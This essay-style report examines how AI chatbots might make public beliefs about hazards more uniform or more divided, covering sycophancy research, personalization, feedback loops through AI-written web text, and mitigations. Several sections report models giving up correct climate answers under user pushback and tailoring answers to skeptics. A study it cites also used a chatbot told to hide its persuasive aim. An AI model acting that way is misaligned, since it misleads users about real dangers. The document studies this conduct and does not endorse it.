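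The skeptics have the better case for familiar hazards. Most adults have heard about climate change and nuclear power for decades, so a chatbot's answer is one more source among many. The opposing argument is stronger for unfamiliar hazards, but it rests on inference, because the people in Wu and colleagues' experiment were checking facts for a bonus, not making real decisions such as whether to keep a child home from school.

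Timing also complicates the comparison, because uptake is probably highest when reach is low. Suppose a new virus appears, and chatbots put one of its risks 20 points higher than people otherwise would. In the first week, 10 percent of people ask, and because they have almost nothing else to go on, they move 90 percent of the way to the answer. The average belief rises by 1.8 points. If everyone instead waits a year, and a third of them then ask but move only 10 percent of the way because they have already formed opinions, the average rises by about 0.7 points. The early rise would also happen within days, everywhere people were asking.

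## Why two people may get different answers

Two neighbors who ask chatbots about the same hazard may get different answers because they used different chatbots, wrote in different languages, shared different things about themselves or argued with the chatbot. Some of these differences would keep people's beliefs different, while others would make beliefs more alike within groups but less alike between them.

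### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user instead of sticking to a correct answer. The usual explanation is post-training. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) describes how people rank several of a model's answers to the same prompt, and how the model learns to agree if they rank an answer higher because it agrees with them.

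Training can turn people's slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose people compare two equally good answers, only one of which agrees with the user, and choose that one 55 times out of 100. In the standard formula for training on such comparisons, the model's odds of agreeing grow by a factor of (55/45)^(1/β), where β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training agrees 88 percent of the time afterward.

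Human raters do tend to prefer agreeable answers, but the preference is less general than this explanation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values in five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

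Developers also use language models to grade answers, which can introduce sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with instructions that emphasized one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed when it shouldn't have in 39.9 percent of tests when the instructions emphasized the value, compared with 36.9 percent when they emphasized the opposite. The gap grew throughout training. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

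### What happens when a user objects

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which tested up to 33 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged 15 models on their correct answers. They first disagreed, then claimed to be experts, then presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

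*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, before the researchers had offered any evidence. (*UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) gives this as eight in ten models, but the figure describes answers.) Together, these figures imply that the models abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers at the first objection and roughly a third in all, but kept most of them throughout.

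A chatbot that gives in to users who disagree with it can leave their beliefs unchanged or push them further apart. Someone who insists that warming is natural keeps that belief and may become more confident in it, because a source that sounds expert now seems to agree. The same could happen to someone who insists that warming will end civilization within ten years. People with no firm opinion accept the chatbot's first answer. Sycophancy would therefore make beliefs more alike among people with weak views, but not among those with the strongest views.

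Whether this polarizes people in practice is less clear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether talking with a measurably sycophantic chatbot pushed people further toward the choice they already favored, and reports that it made them less polarized, possibly because even a flattering answer often mentions a consideration the user had missed. Users may also object fairly rarely, since Tomaino's experiments suggest that people argue less with an AI than with a person.

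### Profiles, memory and politics

Many chatbots can remember earlier conversations or follow standing instructions that the user has written, so they may already have information about the user's views when the user asks a question. That information can change the answer even if the user doesn't object to anything.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of this information by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of 7.0. A profile of somebody else had little effect. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the question, the rise was only 2.4 points. The users were fictional and the researchers wrote the questions to tempt models into agreeing, so these figures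 show how sensitive the models are to a user's profile rather than how often they agree wrongly in daily use.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants compared answers that chatbots generated with and without access to the participants' real conversation history. The answers covered ten political topics, including climate change. The models also guessed the participants' politics, and participants tended to rate these guesses as "somewhat" or "very" accurate, so a chatbot may be able to tailor an answer to views that a user has never stated outright.

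Timoneda tested whether a user's politics change what chatbots say about a hazard. The study used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each, the user revealed randomly assigned views through small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers. On climate change, a score of 10 meant that the answer described warming as serious and caused by humans. The table gives the average scores, excluding refusals.

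| System | User who revealed no view | Strong skeptic | User who strongly accepts the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Four of the systems gave skeptics and believers almost the same answer. Grok's answers to skeptics usually attributed climate change to humans but played down how serious it is, and between a fifth and a third of them supported the skeptics' view outright. Answers to skeptics from Gemma, an open model from Google, were mostly consistent with the science, but only 52 to 58 percent of them took a position. Refusals also make people's views less likely to converge, because a skeptic who gets no answer isn't given a view to move toward.

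The results for vaccine safety were similar but less reassuring. Answers to the most skeptical and most accepting users differed by about 2.8 points for Grok, 2.4 for Gemma and 1.0 for DeepSeek, and by less than 0.3 points for the other three systems.

These results seem to conflict with the UNESCO report, in which every model gave way. The difference probably lies in what the users did. Timoneda's users pressed for an answer without arguing for a side, and on climate change this moved the answers toward the scientific consensus. For the UNESCO report, researchers told the models they were wrong. So a skeptic who only mentions doubts will usually get the consensus answer, while one who disputes that answer has a fair chance of getting the chatbot to back down.

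Answers vary more when the question is about values. On abortion, GPT-5.5's average answer ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones, where 10 meant legal in all cases. Many questions about hazards, such as whether a town should close a profitable but dangerous factory, are partly about values. A chatbot could give everyone the same estimate of the danger but advise people differently on whether to close the factory.

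Personalization may affect one political side more than the other. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test that used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters. Its answers to unrelated questions then followed the politics it had inferred. Without that information, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. If the same holds for hazards, personalization most changes the answers conservatives receive. Kunkel and colleagues' results suggested that climate skeptics' views are the furthest from an ordinary chatbot's answer, so personalization would remove much of the narrowing of differences that a shared answer could produce.

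### When groups become more alike

Tailored answers can still make people more alike within a group. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates agreement with an opinion the user states from agreement with one the model infers from a label such as a party. When users gave both a label and an opinion, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Inferring an opinion from a label relies on a stereotype, so a model might give the same calm answer about flooding to a conservative who worries about it and one who doesn't. Over time, the two could come to think more alike while both moved away from their liberal neighbors.

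Answers about one hazard could also depend on a user's views on another. The Nerve reports that the campaign group Global Witness found chatbots giving climate denial to users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19. If this is common, a person's beliefs about separate dangers would become more closely linked. But the title of Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) indicates that the group tested invented users who seemed receptive to such material, so its results don't show how often ordinary users get these answers. When Timoneda checked whether users' views on abortion affected the answers they got about gun control, only Grok's answers followed those views.

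### The same question in another language

The UNESCO report also compared answers in different languages. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, explains that this part covered five models and 13 languages. Global Issues gives the average accuracy for several of them:

| Language | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| English | 88.6% |
| Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% |
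| Urdu | 81.4% |
| Swahili | 78.3% |

Accuracy in Spanish, French and Portuguese was close to accuracy in English. Kitson reports the explanation that a model's accuracy depends on how much good training text exists in the language of the question, because the model does not necessarily reason in one language and then translate.

The models are nearly twice as likely to give a wrong answer in Swahili as in English. If the questions were the same, the models were right in one language and wrong in the other on at least 10.3 percent of them, and on up to 33.1 percent if they never got the same question wrong in both. People who share a language could therefore come to share errors that speakers of another language don't. Some of the languages in which the models are less accurate are also spoken in places especially vulnerable to climate change, where a mistaken belief about a flood or heatwave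 could do more harm.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the answers make people more or less worried. If the mistakes in Swahili overstated some dangers and understated others, Swahili speakers would be worse informed but not more or less worried on average. Many Swahili speakers can also ask in English. The gap of about 10 points is much smaller than the drop when users argued, so changing language seems to affect these models less than arguing with them does.

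The language of a question can also determine whether a chatbot answers it. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. Epidemics and nuclear accidents can be politically sensitive too, but that research does not show whether chatbots treat questions about them the same way.

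### Wording and the choice of chatbot

People also ask the same thing in different ways. The research on status quo bias found that the chance of chatbots recommending a plan roughly doubled or halved depending on whether the question presented it as new or already in place. A user's tone also matters. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent from users who seemed open to it. Chatbots may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

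Variation in wording does little to keep people's beliefs different unless it is related to what they already think. In the earlier model of a town, the chatbot still made beliefs much more alike when its answers varied at random. But a parent who asks "Could this vaccine hurt my baby?" is probably more worried than one who asks "What is this vaccine for?" If the first question gets a list of side effects and the second gets a paragraph on disease prevention, the answers will tend to preserve the difference in how worried the parents are.

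The choice of chatbot can affect an answer more than anything the user reveals. In Timoneda's climate test, Grok's answers to strong skeptics averaged 6.78 and GPT-5.5's averaged 9.98, a gap of 3.2 points. Grok's answers to strong skeptics and strong believers differed by only about half as much. If skeptics choose Grok because they like its answers, rival chatbots could divide the public much as partisan newspapers do. If people instead use whichever chatbot came with their phone, each company's users may become more alike regardless of their politics. Timoneda's test used scripted users, so it can't show which is happening.

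Developers can also change whom a chatbot agrees with. On abortion, Grok 3 tended to match the views of both liberal and conservative users when it answered them, while Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but no longer for liberals. With refusals counted as neutral, the average answer moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a check of the average alone would have missed most of the change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite OpenAI's account of rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. Sycophancy can therefore rise or fall for millions of users at once, just as a chatbot's estimate of a danger can.

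### A worried and an unworried user

Consider two people who live near a chemical plant. One puts the chance of a serious leak in the next 20 years at 70 percent, and the other puts it at 10 percent. The best evidence supports 30 percent, but every chatbot overstates the danger and starts from an answer of 50. Both people have an uptake of 0.3. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| What the chatbot does | Answers (worried / unworried) | Beliefs afterwards | Average | Gap |
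| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds its answer | 50 / 50 | 64 / 22 | 43 | 42 |
| Moves halfway to the user's view | 60 / 30 | 67 / 16 | 41.5 | 51 |
| Adopts the user's view | 70 / 10 | 70 / 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Goes 10 points beyond the user's view | 80 / 0 | 73 / 7 | 40 | 66 |

The chatbot that keeps the same answer for both people narrows the gap between them from 60 points to 42. It also raises their average from 40 to 43, further from the evidence, although each person ends up closer to the evidence. If a chatbot moves its answer a share y of the way toward the user's view, the effective uptake falls from w to w(1 − y), so moving halfway halves both the narrowing and the shift in the average. The two people move further apart only if the chatbot's answer goes past the user's own view.

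We can use the same numbers to test roughly whether sycophancy has a larger effect than a shared bias. Sycophancy makes the two users' answers differ by y times the gap between their beliefs, while the chatbot's bias shifts both answers by (1 − y) times its size. Here the gap is 60 points and the bias is 20, so sycophancy has the larger effect once y exceeds 0.25. If the two people were asking about a new virus and their estimates were only 5 points apart, y would have to exceed 0.8 with the same bias.

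The 15 models in the UNESCO report abandoned about a third of their correct answers under sustained pressure. If abandoning an answer means fully adopting the user's view, their average y was about 0.33. That is enough to outweigh the bias in the plant dispute but far too little in the virus case. When users only mentioned their views, most of the systems in Timoneda's climate test had a y close to zero. Sycophancy is therefore most likely to outweigh shared bias when people argue with the chatbot about familiar, divisive hazards.

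Different models also share the error of yielding to the user. Someone who argues with one chatbot and then with a rival may get both to give in, and take their agreement as confirmation. Across a population, these errors cancel out only if users push equally hard in both directions. If every chatbot starts with an estimate of 50 percent, and one user in five argues it down to 10 percent while the rest accept the first answer, the average final answer is 42 percent.

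## How AI answers feed back into public debate and later models

An answer about a hazard can spread well beyond the person who asked for it. Suppose a chatbot overstates how often a new tick-borne disease kills people. The error could then travel in a loop:

1. People write about the disease in news stories, forum posts and scientific papers.
2. Developers train a model on this text, and the model picks up mistakes along with facts.
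3. Users ask about the disease and move some way toward the model's answer.
4. Some of them repeat the answer online, and some journalists use a chatbot to write their articles.
5. Developers train the next model on a web that now contains all of this.

Chatbot output can also affect later answers without any new training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. A page that someone wrote with a chatbot on Monday can affect another user's answer on Tuesday.

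### A mathematical model of the loop

Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could leave a population permanently committed to a false belief. In their model, one AI system and a group of people all estimate the same unknown number, such as a death rate. Each gets a new, imperfect measurement every round. The system combines everyone's stated beliefs and broadcasts the result. People then combine that result with their own evidence, without ever talking to one another.

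The problem is double counting. Suppose Ana has seen evidence that a disease is very deadly. An AI system learns this from her, and its answer becomes slightly more alarming. Ana takes the answer as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, although the answer partly reflects her own opinion. The system then learns from her increased certainty.

Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the system's, where 1 means "as trustworthy as my own". With N − 1 people, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

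(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements dominate and the group becomes confident in a wrong value. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

"Wrong" here means only "not exactly right", since the proof sets no minimum size for the error. Because the measurements in the model are unbiased and independent, even an early average from a large group would usually be close to the truth. The loop would do more harm if everyone's early evidence erred in the same direction, as early estimates of the death rate in an outbreak often do, but the model doesn't cover that case.

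The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With 100 million users, the product of the two weights would only need to exceed one in 100 million. But Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. If the system gave all its users together no more weight than one person, lock-in would require people to trust the system more than themselves.

### Simulated people and real conversations

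Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a language model. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, differing opinions from a Reddit debating forum and told them to consult an expert, which was the same model and got its views from the 100 copies. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the copies started in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were close to 0.9. On the other three topics, opinions also ended near one extreme or the other.

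The convergence is not surprising, because even small shifts add up over 200 consultations. The drift to an extreme is more interesting, because simple averaging would have left the agents near the middle, but it could be a quirk of how this model summarizes or revises opinions. The researchers also set the agents' level of trust and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but not how people would behave in one.

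For evidence about people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree, with related concepts close together, and measured how widely users' messages ranged across it. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

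If the loop narrows people's thinking, this range should shrink over time, and faster whenever a version trained on newer human text replaces an old one. The range fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the evidence for a general decline was mixed. The evidence on new versions was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could test, though other measures gave much weaker results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for factors such as language, all six estimates pointed downward, but only two were statistically significant.

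After a switch, the range of concepts began to fall faster or rise more slowly. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but the statistical method tests for a change in the slope of the trend, not an immediate drop.

People may also change what they type without changing what they believe. Someone might stop asking about religion but keep asking about elections because the new version handles some requests better. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers some people see.

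### Answers that reach people who never asked

Chatbots can also act as what Kasperson and colleagues called "amplification stations," which change the information they receive and pass it on. The changed information may reach people who have never used a chatbot.

Researchers have measured how much published text shows signs of AI writing. The table draws on Russell, Karpinska and colleagues' *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025); *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026); Dolezal, Alam and colleagues' *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026); Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), which reports figures from the search-marketing firm Graphite; Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026); and Visokay, Pan and colleagues' *The uneven rise of AI-generated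 web content* (2026).

| Text | Date | Share with signs of AI writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| Open-access medical articles | March 2025 | 11.2% |
| Newly published websites (Dolezal and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| New online articles in English (Axios) | Early 2025 to March 2026 | about half |
| All English-language web pages (Pew Research Center) | July 2026 | 10% |
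| All web pages, any language (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | about 24% |

The last two rows differ partly because Pew counted only the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors, including missed AI text. They also found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since then.

AI writing in newspapers is more common on some subjects that concern hazards. Russell and colleagues found the highest rate in weather articles, at 27.7 percent, followed by rates of 16.1 percent for science and technology and 11.7 percent for health. The rate for crime, the classic subject of research on television and fear, was only 5.2 percent. Small papers used AI far more than large ones. Readers would rarely know, since only 7 of 200 flagged articles checked by hand disclosed it. The share may have grown since. *Frontier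 models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector flagged 188 of 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, but the study was testing detectors, not estimating how common AI writing is.

An article flagged as AI-written does not necessarily pass on a chatbot's judgment of a risk, because the reporter may have done all the research and used AI only to tidy the prose. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a study of more than 40,000 news articles in which AI text appeared mostly in introductions rather than conclusions. But Russell and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 41 percent of the articles labeled as fully AI-generated, so some newspapers are publishing chatbots' mistakes.

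People who go to official sources see much less AI-written text. Pew found signs of AI writing on about 1 percent of .gov and .edu pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 11.6 percent for the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5 percent for the least linked.

Online discussion also seems to have remained mostly human-written, at least through 2024. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined long comments in 51 Reddit communities and set a strict threshold for calling them machine-written. The machine-written share peaked at 6.33 percent in a forum for science questions but never exceeded 1.28 percent in the main politics forum, perhaps because people go there to express their own views. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments grew no faster in communities where people ask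 for information than in others.

AI text that people pass on could make hazards seem either more or less frightening. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages. They were also 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning, although both groups were very varied (similarity scores of 0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means identical). The researchers found no significant link between the spread of AI text and factual errors. They did not look at hazards separately, so it is unclear whether AI-written pages about floods or vaccines are also more positive.

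### The shortcut through search

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment, then ran an AI-text detector on the pages the chatbots cited. The detector classified about 16 percent of the pages it could check as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3 percent for ChatGPT to 27.8 percent for Copilot, so users of some chatbots are much more exposed to this feedback loop than users of others. The true share is probably higher, because in a test the detector missed almost a third of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated pages were less accurate.

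In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when a model keeps finding its own writing. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of documents found in a search.) A model first answered a question using real web pages. The researchers then had it turn an answer into an article, added the article to its sources and asked the question again, for up to 30 rounds. In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. One self-written article could be enough to start this process, because models cited their own writing more than other sources, even those of similar quality. When the researchers repeated a simulation, the model often settled on a different answer.

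That last result is troubling because it means an answer can become dominant by luck. But Druck and Smith, who work at Graphite, mostly used questions such as who the best video game streamers are, and excluded questions with one correct answer. They also added no new human writing during the simulations, whereas health agencies and reporters would keep publishing during a real outbreak.

### How far the loop could magnify an error

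The earlier model of a town gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose post-training makes a model overstate a risk by 20 points, the public starts out accurate, reach is 0.4 and uptake is 0.3. The public's average is then 2.4 points too high. If 24 percent of new text repeats the model's figure and the rest reflects public opinion, the text overstates the risk by 6.6 points on average. A new model that learns from this text and gets the same post-training will overstate it by 26.6 points, and the error in later models will level off at about 30 points.

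So the feedback loop makes a persistent error about 50 percent larger. If the developer fixes the post-training, the next model inherits only the 6.6 points, the one after that inherits about 2.2, and the error soon disappears. AI text also probably makes up less than 24 percent of models' training data, because developers can favor well-known sites.

This version is much less alarming than lock-in because people only move part of the way toward an answer, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model they also become more certain each time. The outcome therefore depends on whether people treat a repeated claim as new evidence. The experiments in which people treated correlated signals as independent suggest that some people do.

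### A distorted picture of public opinion

Language models can also affect what officials think the public believes. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, researchers gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 people who had taken a national climate survey and had the models predict their answers to 20 questions. The predictions had 27.9 percent less variance than the real answers, so their standard deviation was about 15 percent smaller.

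In general, the models overestimated concern among less concerned groups and underestimated it among more concerned ones. The errors also followed stereotypes. In the survey, White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same group, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted that women would be more concerned than men in all three groups.

Any method that predicts each person's most likely answer from demographics will lose some variety. Two moderate women of the same age in Ohio may disagree completely about climate change, but a model given only this description will predict the same answer for both. The errors about Black women are harder to excuse, because the models were given both race and gender.

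The same researchers report that at least seven American federal agencies were using AI tools to analyze public comments by 2024. These tools work from real comments, so they may not make the same mistakes. If they did, an official planning to move homes out of a flood zone might read that residents were mildly worried, when a fifth were terrified and another fifth thought the danger was invented. The plan would then be too slow for some residents and meet unexpected resistance from others.

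Such a summary could also change what people think their neighbors believe. Kuran and Sunstein argued that people keep unpopular doubts to themselves. If a local paper reported that nearly everyone was mildly worried, people who were terrified and people who dismissed the risk might both speak up less. Public debate would then look more uniform even if nobody had changed their mind, and later models would be trained on it. This is plausible, but the climate study did not test it.

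### When the answers change on the same day

Training a new model on new text takes time, but a company can update an existing chatbot in a day. An update would matter most in an emergency, when many people are asking questions and few have firm opinions.

Suppose that in the first week of an outbreak, 30 percent of adults ask a chatbot how deadly the virus is, hear "10 percent" and believe it. The company then updates the chatbot to answer "1 percent" and explain why early figures are too high. If only a third of those users ask again, 10 percent of adults correct their belief and 20 percent still believe the old figure. The alarm would therefore be more synchronized than the correction, because the news prompts people to ask the first time but may not prompt them to check again. The update would also leave users with different beliefs depending on when they last asked.

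A company could instead stop its chatbot from estimating death rates and send users to a health agency, much as Google turns off its AI summaries for some breaking news. If the agency has good information, millions of people could switch to a better source at the same time. If it has published nothing yet, they will look elsewhere and may form very different ideas. Rival companies would probably make such changes at different times, so each change would mainly cause that company's own users to shift together.

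Updates have changed models' answers in documented cases, including the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew and the change in Grok's answers about abortion. Neither case includes a measurement of users' beliefs before and after the update. The version switches in WildChat come closer because they concern users' own messages, but those messages show what people discussed, not how dangerous they thought it was.

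A proper test would survey people daily before and after a chatbot update, and compare users of the updated chatbot with users of one that had not changed. In an emergency that comparison would be essential, because the news that led a company to change its chatbot would also change people's minds directly.

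## What could limit shared error

Measures against shared error have three possible aims, which can conflict: correcting a bias that several chatbots share, keeping a range of defensible views in circulation, and preventing millions of people from changing their minds in the same week.

Climate scientists strongly agree that humans are warming the planet. If several chatbots understated the human role, developers should make all of them give the same, correct answer, even though public views would become more uniform, because keeping the answers varied would mean keeping some of them wrong. The correction would be sudden. A developer could make it more gradual by updating the chatbot for a tenth of its users each day, but users would then get the wrong answer for an average of four and a half extra days.

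Developers can't correct their chatbots toward an agreed probability of a catastrophe from AI, because experts don't have one. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. If chatbots persuaded everyone that the probability was 10 percent, the public would agree on a figure that experts still dispute.

Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and that decision can be a shared error too. Early in an outbreak, a death rate may look settled only because every source repeats it.

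### Warning users

The simplest measure is to warn people before they talk to a chatbot. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested this on Americans in two experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, sometimes make mistakes, and can be instructed to persuade. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

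Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 60 percent. It had no significant effect on trust in generative AI. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

The true reduction might be closer to a quarter than a half. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, while attitudes in the control groups moved by 8.4 points on average. This ratio is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. It may also understate the warning's effect. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again, so some of the 8.4 points probably wasn't persuasion, and a warning couldn't have prevented it.

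In the model of a town, a warning lowers uptake, which reduces the benefit of a right answer as much as the harm of a wrong one. Suppose someone puts the chance of a chemical leak at 70 percent, and a chatbot correctly answers 30 percent. With an uptake of 0.3, she revises her estimate to 58 percent. If a warning halves her uptake, she revises it only to 64 percent, which is further from the truth. A better warning would make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, which Orchinik and Rand leave to future research. They also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, and many beliefs about hazards are factual.

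### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether that knowledge makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, and the third saw the same notice plus a statement that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The statement quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide this goal.

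| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (points) |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked to one. People who saw the instructions said they looked for flaws more and argued back more in their heads. Tomaino's experiments suggested that people argue less with an AI than with a person, and disclosure may partly reverse that.

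Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive, and required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation. In daily life, people might leave the conversation as soon as they saw the notice, or grow used to it and stop noticing it. The notice also has to be true, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Disclosure should help most when somebody has slanted a chatbot on purpose, for example when a pesticide maker's chatbot plays down the risks of its products. But a chatbot that learned an error from public text has no hidden instructions to disclose. An honest notice would say that nobody had told it what to argue, which might make people more willing to believe the error. Instructing chatbots to use only accurate arguments made them worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but it has a similar weakness. A model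 can't leave out a false claim that it has learned as true. A notice could instead report a model's record, for example that it overestimated the chance of events by 10 points in tests, but neither experiment included such a notice.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Training could change chatbots' answers so that when one is wrong about a hazard, another is right. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a particular case. Three models trained on separate samples of data will all misjudge it 0.1 percent of the time, while three copies of one model will all misjudge it 10 percent of the time. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues ask how much of this advantage developers can keep if they all train on the same data.

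Their main result relies on replicability. Training involves random choices, and a number called a seed determines them. A training method is replicable if models trained with the same seed almost always give the same verdict on a case, even when they learned from different samples of data. A model's errors therefore depend mostly on its seed, and each developer can use a different one.

Let q be the chance that a trained model gets a particular case wrong, averaged over seeds and samples. Let ρ be the chance that two samples lead the same seed to different verdicts. Call a seed bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than half of all possible samples. If q is 10 percent, at most 20 percent of seeds can be bad, since otherwise the average error would be higher than 10 percent. The remaining danger is that the shared sample is unusual and makes good seeds go wrong, which is rare when ρ is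 small. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the developers get a sample on which the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 0.1, ρ at 0.0001 and three models, this limit is about 0.9 percent, and it holds for at least 99 percent of samples. That is much better than three copies of the same model. But making ρ ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as much data or more, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that giving each model its own data is usually more practical.

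Different seeds also can't make up for missing data. In the earlier example of a drug that harms one patient in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 patients has a 37 percent chance of including no one the drug harms. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take about 46,000 patients.

Sharing a pretrained model causes a similar problem. Suppose three companies build chatbots on the same pretrained model, which has a 20 percent chance of a blind spot for a rare disease. If it has the blind spot, each chatbot is wrong about the disease half the time; otherwise, none of them is ever wrong about it. All three are wrong together 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if each company had pretrained its own model.

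The theorem covers only yes-or-no verdicts with a definite right answer, not numerical estimates or written text. It also concerns the chance that every model fails, which matters to a loan applicant who can try another bank, but someone who asks only one chatbot doesn't benefit if the others are right.

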